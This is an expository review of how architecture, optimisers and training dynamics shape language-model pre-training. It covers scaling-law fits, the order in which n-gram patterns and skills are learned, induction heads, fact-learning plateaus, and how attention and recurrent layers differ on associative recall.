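# How architecture, optimiser and training dynamics shape what language models learn in pre-training

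## What a mechanistic account of pre-training has to explain

Pre-training is the first stage in building a large language model. Developers take a neural network with random weights and train it to predict the next piece of text across a collection that can run to trillions of words. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but they start from the weights that pre-training produced.

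Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, predict a model's average prediction error fairly well from its size and the amount of training text. They don't explain why the error falls, and they don't predict the order in which abilities appear or the effect of a new architecture or training algorithm. A mechanistic account would have to do both, starting from the structure of the network, the rule that updates its weights and the statistics of text.

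### The parts of a training run

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that came next had probability p, the loss at that position is −log p. The average over many positions is the next-token cross-entropy, usually called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens is about one in seven.

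Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Through residual connections, each part adds its output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. A vector h becomes h + attention(h), and the feed-forward part then adds its output to that sum. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

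Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce any deep learning system to an architecture, a data set, a task and a learning rule. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole collection would take far too long, so each step estimates it from a batch, a small sample of the text, which adds random noise. Practical optimisers such as AdamW and Muon reshape the gradient before taking the step. The learning rate also changes over the run, usually with a short warm-up, a phase of large steps and a decay towards the end.

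Simon and colleagues point out that anyone running the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. The training is still hard to explain because billions of weights interact and the data have no simple description.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

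L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the shortfall of the best possible transformer with N parameters. B/D^β is the further shortfall from taking a finite number of gradient steps on a finite sample.

The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that case the formula gives

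- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Because the exponents are small, halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI disputed these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula again, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version worse. For Chinchilla itself, the new constants give a loss of about 1.97, close to the old figure. But the loss is divided quite differently among the terms, with E rising by 0.13 and the data term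 falling from 0.163 to about 0.075. This matters because a theory of the data term has to explain the size of that term rather than the total loss.

The exponent α also depends on what one counts as a parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. This ambiguity barely affected the fit or the rule of thumb drawn from it, about 20 training tokens per parameter. But when they added or subtracted a constant of up to roughly 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Such a constant is plausible, because leaving out the embedding table shrinks small models proportionally far more than large ones. By their standard formula, the table makes up about 40% of the smallest network in the study and about 1% of the largest.

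Better data fitting does not fully solve the problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

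Adding a model-size term to a data term may be wrong, because it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated the interaction between size and data directly and found that extra data helps large models more. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E. On their own training runs, this cut the error on the most distant extrapolations from 5.17% to 0.70%. On a larger public set of runs, the errors in the same comparison were nearly equal (2.46% and 2.31%), although the gain was clear when they extrapolated in size or data alone.

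### What the formula leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues had a reason for using three terms, but little reason for the particular exponents. The theory they cite, for two-layer networks and for gradient methods in general, suggests exponents near 1/2, but their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The power law is therefore an observation at this point. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits decades before Newton derived the laws. Researchers are now trying to derive the power law from the statistics of text or the geometry of the network, and have proposed several theories.

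A loss value is also a poor guide to what a model can do, because it is an average and many different changes can lower it by the same amount. A drop of 0.01 could come from a tiny gain on every token, or from the model giving the correct token 2.7 times as much probability in one case in a hundred, such as wherever a name recurs, with no change elsewhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review evidence that individual abilities can appear abruptly while the overall loss declines smoothly.

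The formula also has no variable for the architecture, the optimiser or the schedule. Their effects are included in the constants. The size term refers to the best transformer with N parameters, so a network with a different kind of layer has a different size term. The data term refers to the result of a certain number of gradient steps, so it depends on the optimiser used.

The learning rate schedule shows how much this can matter. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times the compute, one should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow about equally. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for all runs. A loss measured partway through a schedule, before the learning rate has come down, is higher than the loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues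 argue that this made training on less data look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of data.

Other changes to the training recipe also change the formula's constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Their exponents were similar to those of ordinary models, but making the best use of a given compute budget required 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla rule. The training text also affects the constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and got 0.353 for both exponents, which it had assumed to be equal.

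### Zipf's law

Many proposed mechanisms depend on the fact that a few words in text are very common and most are very rare. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank from most to least common.

If a language has 50,000 words and follows Zipf's law exactly, each word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the most common word makes up 1/11.4 of all text, or 8.8%. In a sample of a million words, it occurs about 88,000 times, the word at rank 100 about 880 times, and the word at rank 10,000 about 9 times. The hundred most common words make up 46% of the sample, and the 40,000 rarest, four fifths of the vocabulary, make up 14%.

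Real text only approximates this curve, but the imbalance still shapes training. Every batch contains many examples of the common words. A given rare word is missing from many small batches and contributes almost nothing to the average gradient, but rare words together are a substantial part of what the model has to predict. Word combinations and facts also have long-tailed frequency distributions. Barez and colleagues report that corpus frequency is the main predictor of the order in which language models acquire words, which is not too surprising given this imbalance.

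### How researchers study training

Most research on how language models work internally studies them after training. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that this cannot amount to an explanation, because a model is a snapshot of a process. In their view, an explanation must cover why training produced a behaviour as well as how the final weights carry it out. Their example is neurons that respond to only one class of input. Research has shown that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, though they had earlier looked like a promising way to understand how a network classifies things.

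Some questions about a trained network can be answered without its training history. Researchers have recovered the algorithm that a small network uses for modular addition by analysing its trained weights. But they needed earlier checkpoints to see that the algorithm had been developing gradually for a long time before the network's accuracy on new examples jumped. Biderman and colleagues also warn that prediction is not enough, since one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the trend. Evidence about the causes comes from solvable models, interventions on training and measurements across checkpoints.

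A solvable model is a learning problem simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose a network has a separate weight w for each pattern in the text, with a correct value w*, and a pattern that occurs in a fraction p of the examples contributes ½p(w − w*)² to the loss. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the error in that weight by (1 − ηp), where η is the learning rate. After t steps the error is about e^(−ηpt) times its initial value, so a pattern ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. The cause of the delay is clear in this model, but transformers may not behave this way, because they do not keep one weight per pattern and practical optimisers do not take plain gradient steps. More realistic toy settings have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results from small networks trained repeatedly on arithmetic carry over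 to large-scale pre-training.

Researchers can test whether the formation of a circuit causes an ability to arise by changing one part of training and comparing the results. An induction head, for example, is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If disabling this circuit in a trained model makes the model worse at using earlier text, that shows the model now needs the circuit, but not that the ability arose because the circuit formed. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it did by altering the attention computation so that the circuit, which normally needs two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the ability came earlier.

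That is strong causal evidence for the models tested, but an architectural change may affect several things at once, and a result at one size may not hold at another. These experiments can also require a lot of compute. One that Barez and colleagues describe required training three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each to test the effect of filtering the data.

Measurements across checkpoints are much easier to make, because several groups have released the weights saved throughout entire training runs. They show when changes happen during training, including changes that can't be detected in the final model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a task on which a model does worse partway through training than it does earlier or later. When performance is lowest, the model already copies a repeated name into its answer, but the computation that later suppresses the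 wrong name is still weak.

An internal change that comes before a new ability does not necessarily cause it, and a measurement may pick up information that the model does not use. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which covers six model sizes at eight checkpoints each, directions inside the network became readable long before changing them had any effect on the output. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that an internal change precedes a new ability come from researchers who studied the finished mechanism first and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it. Researchers still rarely predict anything other than the overall loss before a training run.

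## The order in which patterns and circuits are learned

A language model's predictions depend at first mostly on how common each word is, then on the previous word, and later on longer stretches of text. More specific abilities, such as copying a name from earlier in a document or recalling a fact, need particular circuits, some of which form quite suddenly. The broad order is similar in very different models, so it is unclear how much the architecture matters.

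### From word frequencies to longer contexts

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. A unigram model predicts each word only from its overall frequency. A bigram model also uses the previous word, so it gives "York" a low probability in most places and a high one after "New". A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. These models are tables of counts, so researchers can compare a checkpoint's predictions with each model's and see which they resemble most.

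One reason to expect models to learn short patterns first is that long ones are rarer. A five-word sequence can't be more common than any word pair inside it, and in the solvable model with one weight per pattern, rarer patterns take longer to learn.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, gave another reason. They expanded the average loss around the mean input, which turns it into a sum of terms of the form

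(k-th derivative of the loss) × (k-th moment of the data) / k!

The first moment is the mean, the second describes how pairs of inputs vary together, and so on. For text, the moments provably correspond to the frequencies of token combinations, and the order of the moment matches the number of tokens. Dividing the kth-order term by k! makes the low-order terms dominate at the start of training, provided the derivatives are well behaved. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because the derivatives change as the network learns.

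Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia, has released checkpoints from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues counted the unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training text and generated artificial text from each set of counts. The unigram text has realistic word frequencies but a random order, and the bigram text has realistic word pairs but lacks longer patterns.

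The loss on the unigram text reached its low point first, followed by the loss on the bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacks. Belrose and colleagues attribute a second fall in the losses after that step to in-context learning, which means using information in the current text to improve predictions without changing any weights. Consistent with this, the largest model's loss late in training was lower for tokens further into an artificial text. But this evidence is correlational, and in smaller models the loss rose again towards the end of training.

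Pythia models are all transformers, so they can't show whether the order depends on attention. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints from transformers and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. A recurrent model compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of attending to it directly. For the closest comparison, they trained one model of each architecture on the same text in the same order, and repeated this with six random seeds.

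Researchers recorded the log-probability that every checkpoint assigned to tens of thousands of words, in sentences that were not in the training data. In all the models, the correlation between these log-probabilities and unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the longer n-grams gained influence, the correlation with the shorter ones fell, most of all in the larger models.

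Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict these log-probabilities from three simple quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variance, though the equivalent peak in other models was as low as 86%. The 98% figure comes from early in training, when word frequency has the most influence, and mostly shows that the model does little at that point beyond tracking frequencies.

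The share that the three heuristics explain falls later in training, but it never drops below half after the first steps. It falls most in the largest Pythia models, which by then outperform the small ones on standard benchmarks. The abilities people care about therefore probably lie in the part that the heuristics don't explain.

The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later. The amount of text processed did not explain the differences either, since models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per step generally needed fewer steps than Pythia models that processed about 2 million.

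### The order of skills

Comparing a model with n-gram tables can't show when it becomes able to translate a word or change a verb's form. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested transformers on 91 small tasks during training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different data. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

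The models first learned to copy and to work out what a pronoun refers to in simple cases. They next learned to change between upper and lower case, then to change word forms, then to translate and do other tasks that need stored knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Part of this agreement comes from models failing to learn the same tasks, because all the tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking.

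The composite task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. A model can evidently sometimes solve a composite task before it is good at every component on its own, or at least before it passes the threshold on all of them.

The agreement between models depends heavily on the threshold used to date a skill. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used a certain fraction of each model's own best accuracy. They argue that this threshold is misleading because a weak model can get most of the way to its own best accuracy while still being bad at the task. That seems right, but it also means that what models share is the order in which tasks become feasible, and their learning curves may differ in shape.

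The internal vectors that a model produces while doing a task also help predict when it learns that task. Liu and colleagues predicted the accuracy curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. Their predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. The typical error rose sharply when they used only simple tasks for the prediction, so the curves of composite tasks share something that the curves of their components lack.

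### When the output lags behind

All of these dates come from what a model outputs, and the last step in producing an output is itself learned. A matrix called the readout, or unembedding, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product h · w, where h is the model's final internal vector and w is the token's row. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

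Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so a model can start giving the right answer because its internal vector improved, because the readout did, or both. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found something similar in a small solvable network, where the output weights develop before the attention weights do.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from step 1,000 of Pythia's one-billion-parameter model. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal vector makes "are" the more likely word. Simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors could also detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own readout reflected it.

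To track the readout itself over training, He and colleagues decomposed its rows into a dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction shared by a group of tokens, and a small fraction of the features is enough to approximate any row. They fitted a single dictionary to all checkpoints at once, because it's hard to match features between dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint. Each feature keeps its identity throughout but can change in direction and strength, so one can see it emerge, persist or fade.

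In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3.4 billion tokens. Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became detectable in its rows during the same period. He and colleagues then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between internal information and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

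This problem affects early dates more than late ones. The n-gram stages overlap with the window or come just before it, whereas most of the skills Liu and colleagues tracked appear well after it. Induction heads are easier to date because attention weights can be measured without using the readout.

### How an induction head works

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head brings over from that position.

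Take the tokens "Ada", "Kern", "sang", ".", "Ada". The next token is likely to be "Kern", even if the model has never encountered this person in training. Two heads in different layers can produce that prediction:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it adds the information "the previous token was Ada" to the vector for "Kern".
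2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at position 5 that matches positions preceded by "Ada". Position 2 now has a matching key, so the head attends to it.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at position 2, which raises the score of "Kern" as the next token.

One layer is not normally enough. Before the first head runs, the vector at position 2 contains "Kern" and its position but nothing about "Ada", so the query has nothing to match.

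Researchers detect induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one the first time. The average is the prefix-matching score. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them.

In their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a narrow window, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The loss drops noticeably at the same time, and the models become better at using earlier text. They call the change that let one-layer models form the circuit a "smeared key". It replaces the key at position i with

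s · k(i) + (1 − s) · k(i−1)

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The key for "Kern" can now include part of the key for "Ada", so the match in step 2 works without a previous-token head. The transition also came earlier in deeper models, so a small change in architecture can decide both whether and when it happens. Mamba and RWKV have a similar mixing of neighbouring tokens built in.

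### What sets the time of formation

The theory by Muşat and colleagues explains why the circuit takes time to form. In their task, a network with two attention layers receives N pairs of an item and a label, followed by a repeat of one item, and has to output that item's label. If each vector has D dimensions, the network has 28D² weights, or 280,000 for D = 100. If the weights start at zero, only 19 independent numbers change during training.

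The proof uses symmetry. The data have no preferred direction, so applying the same rotation E to all the item vectors must leave the relevant block G of the average gradient unchanged. But the rotation also turns G into EGEᵀ, so G must equal EGEᵀ for every E. This holds only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which takes a single number to describe. Some of the blocks that handle positions need a second number, and other blocks have to be zero. Since the weights start at zero and each step adds matrices of this form, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace.

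In experiments, three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. The number α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved the same item, and γ passes that label to the output. A network learned in nearly the same way, and slightly faster, when only these three numbers could change.

The three develop from the output backwards. An untrained attention layer averages the context, and the correct label's share of that average is proportional to 1/N. This gives γ a weak but useful gradient, and γ grows in a time proportional to N. The gradient for β depends on two such averages, so it is proportional to 1/N², and β takes a time proportional to N² to grow. Once β and γ are in place, α follows quickly. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to learn.

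These results rely on strong assumptions: the weights start at exactly zero, each step uses the gradient over all possible data, and the network has no feed-forward layers. The proof of the N² result also assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular and that training can change only the three numbers.

In natural text, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers with different batch and context sizes, added Pythia checkpoints of up to 7 billion parameters, and fitted the number of updates U before induction heads appear:

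U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context to 2,048 tokens reduces this to about 1,820 updates, but each update now uses twice as much text, so the total rises to 60 million tokens. A fixed window such as 2.5 to 5 billion tokens can therefore only apply to particular training settings.

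The two results are compatible because "longer context" means something different in each. In the theory, the loss comes from a single prediction, and only one earlier pair is relevant however long the context is, so extra pairs just make the right one harder to find. In natural text, a longer context contains more repetitions, and the model makes a prediction at every token, so each update carries more information about copying. Aoyama and colleagues use this explanation to reconcile their results with a different synthetic study, but it applies equally well here.

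They also varied the amount of repetition directly. More repeated word pairs made the prefix-matching score rise faster once it had started, but did not make it start significantly earlier. In further experiments with artificial text, they varied how often a token A recurs after an earlier "A B" and how reliably B follows it again. Induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 30% of the time, but never formed when B followed only 10% of the time, even if A recurred at 90% of positions.

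The shape of the word distribution also mattered near the boundary between success and failure. With recurrence at 10% and reliability at 30%, heads formed only in artificial languages that, like natural language, had both a Zipf-like distribution and groups of words that behave alike.

### In-context learning with less copying

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. One reason was that a standard measure of in-context learning jumps when these heads form during training. The measure is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which grows as a model makes better use of earlier text.

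Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained two one-billion-parameter transformers on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. In the "Ada Kern" example, the model would get no credit for predicting the second "Kern". Ordinary text is so repetitive that this excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

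The altered model was much worse at copying repeated random sequences. Its accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's at the end of training, and at step 5,000 it was 13.3%, against 93.7% for the normal model. A control run that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop was caused by which tokens were left out, not by the smaller amount of training signal. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them abruptly. In the altered model, only one head did, and it developed gradually.

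But the altered model could still learn from examples when the answer was not there to copy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to produce "Cairo" from its own knowledge. On 34 tasks of this kind, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed such cases, the altered model was ahead, with 22.1% against 15.1%, so part of the normal model's earlier score had come from copying answers.

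They also recalculated the 50th-versus-500th-token measure using only tokens that copying can't predict. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The smeared-key result still holds for the transition in loss and copying, but that transition is much weaker evidence about in-context learning in general than Olsson and colleagues had thought.

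The experiment did not eliminate copying completely, and with an average near 20%, both models failed most of the time. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, but additional runs, including one of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, showed similar trends. More demanding kinds of in-context learning may still depend on induction heads.

### The plateau before facts are learned

Recalling a fact also depends on attention circuits, but these form while performance appears flat. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 44 million parameters on synthetic biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The tests used new wordings, so memorising sentences was not enough.

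The models first learned how common each attribute value is. If there are 100 equally likely universities, a model that has learned only these frequencies has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, on the university's name. The loss then stayed at a baseline like this for a long time before the models began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

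When a model recalls a fact about a person, an early attention layer first combines the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then use the combined name to retrieve what the weights store about the person, and a later attention layer moves the relevant attribute to the position where the model must predict it. The training signal travels back through this later layer. If the layer attends little to the name when the model predicts, for example, the wrong university, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, and the weights that should store the fact barely change.

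Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at various points in its training, then training new models from scratch with the saved patterns in place of their own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage attention goes to words such as "works for", which identify the type of attribute but not the person.

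The model therefore makes progress even while the loss curve is flat, and the missing attention circuit limits its learning. This doesn't fully explain why the plateau lasts longer when there are more people. Part of the reason may be statistical, since a model has to see the same person several times before it has any evidence that the attributes belong together.

Making some people appear much more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau, presumably because the circuit can develop on the common people and then work for everyone. However, the model then learned about the rare people more slowly, a problem that the choice of optimiser can also ease or worsen. Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by changing the balance between common and rare people during training.

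### How much a shared order says about architecture

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main, perhaps decisive, influence on the phases. Their evidence is good for n-grams. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of their matched transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even though the models process earlier text in very different ways. Both the rarity argument and the expansion of the loss predict this, because neither depends on the model having attention.

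The evidence is much weaker for later stages of training. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens. The results for models with billions of parameters all come from transformers, as do the results on the order in which skills are learned. The test words also came from single sentences, which rarely require a model to retrieve something from far back, the task where a fixed-size state should be the biggest handicap. A correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variance in one model's predictions unexplained by the other's, which is easily enough for the models to differ on rare names or facts.

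Similar learning curves can also come from different mechanisms. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases of fact learning when they replaced attention with recurrent layers. The attention-pattern experiment can't explain the plateau in these networks, because they have no attention patterns. Either the recurrent layers develop an equivalent way to access the name, or the plateau has another cause there.

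The smeared-key experiment is direct evidence that architecture matters, because it changed the keys but not the training objective. The statistics of text seem to largely determine which patterns are worth learning first, but the architecture affects whether and how soon a model can learn them.

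## How attention and recurrent layers differ in retrieving earlier text

An attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token, whereas a recurrent layer has only its fixed-size state. The difference matters most when a model has to retrieve a particular item from far back in the text.

The usual test of this ability is associative recall. A model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by one of the keys, such as "C". It must then output that key's value, here "3".

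### How each layer stores and reads pairs

Both kinds of layer compute a key k, a value v and a query q from each token's vector. In ordinary attention, also called softmax attention, the output at position t is

o(t) = Σ a(i) v(i), where a(i) = e^(q(t)·k(i)) / Σ e^(q(t)·k(j))

The sums run over all positions up to t. The weights a(i) add up to one, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the keys that match the query best. The layer has to store every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

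Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division. The output is then Σ (q(t)·k(i)) v(i), which equals S(t) q(t) for a matrix S that the layer updates at each token:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The layer can discard the individual keys and values because S already contains their sum. The layer's memory use and its computation per token stay the same however long the text is.

However, the stored pairs can interfere with one another. Suppose the keys have two dimensions and the values are single numbers. The layer stores the key (1, 0) with the value 2, then the key (0, 1) with the value 5, so S is (2, 5). Each key retrieves its own value exactly because the keys are perpendicular. Adding the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 7 changes S to (6.2, 10.6). The three keys now retrieve 6.2, 10.6 and 12.2 instead of 2, 5 and 7. In D dimensions, at most D keys can all be perpendicular to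 one another, so some interference is unavoidable with more than D keys.

Softmax attention handles the same three pairs much better. With the query (10, 0), it gives the first value about 98% of the weight and returns 2.09. A longer query doesn't help linear attention, because it multiplies the weights on the right and wrong values by the same factor. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (2024) that a recurrent layer would need an infinitely large state to reproduce softmax attention exactly. This is because the exponential expands into 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + …, and each further power requires additional features of the keys in the state.

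Newer recurrent layers reduce the interference in two ways. The first is a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number α between 0 and 1 before adding the new pair. With α = 0.5 at every step of the example, the third key retrieves 9.3, which is closer to 7. But the first pair has faded to a quarter of its strength, so gating mainly helps retrieve recent text.

The delta rule first reads what the state returns for the new key and then adds only the correction:

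S(t) = S(t−1) + β (v(t) − S(t−1) k(t)) k(t)ᵀ

In the example, the state (2, 5) returns 5.2 for the third key. With β = 1, the layer adds the missing 1.8, so the key retrieves 7. The first two keys now retrieve 3.08 and 6.44, much closer to 2 and 5 than with plain linear attention. The rule also overwrites outdated values. If the key (1, 0) is stored first with the value 2 and later with 9, plain linear attention returns 11, while the delta rule returns 9. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet combines it with a forget gate.

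State-space models such as Mamba come from a different line of research but work similarly. They update a state h from the input u and read an output y from it:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) u(t), y(t) = C(t) h(t)

In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to keep and what to let fade.

### What small models learn on associative recall

Besides avoiding interference, a layer has to form the right key-value pairs. In "C 3", the key and the value are separate tokens that the model must connect. A transformer does this with an induction head, which uses two layers.

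Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested whether other architectures learn the same solution. They trained small models on sequences of 32 key-value pairs, then replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which lowered the probability of the correct answer to below 8%. They then restored the original internal vector at a single position just before the second layer. If restoring it at the value recovers the correct answer, the first layer has already copied the key to the value, as in induction. The first layer has done the whole task if restoring the vector at the final query recovers the answer.

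The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention. Hyena, BaseConv and H3 are earlier designs that use convolutions or state-space layers.

| Architecture | Intact input | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
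| Mamba | 90.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use two-layer induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet solve the task within the first layer. To find out how Mamba does this, Arora and colleagues varied the short convolution that the layer applies before updating its state. This convolution replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. Mamba failed to learn the task when they removed the convolution or limited it to the current token, but covering just one earlier token was enough for it to succeed.

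Restoring the convolution's output showed that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the key's information was at the start of the next pair. In "C 3 F", for instance, the convolution at "F" can combine "C" and "3". The state then stores this association and retrieves it later, so Arora and colleagues count the process as induction too.

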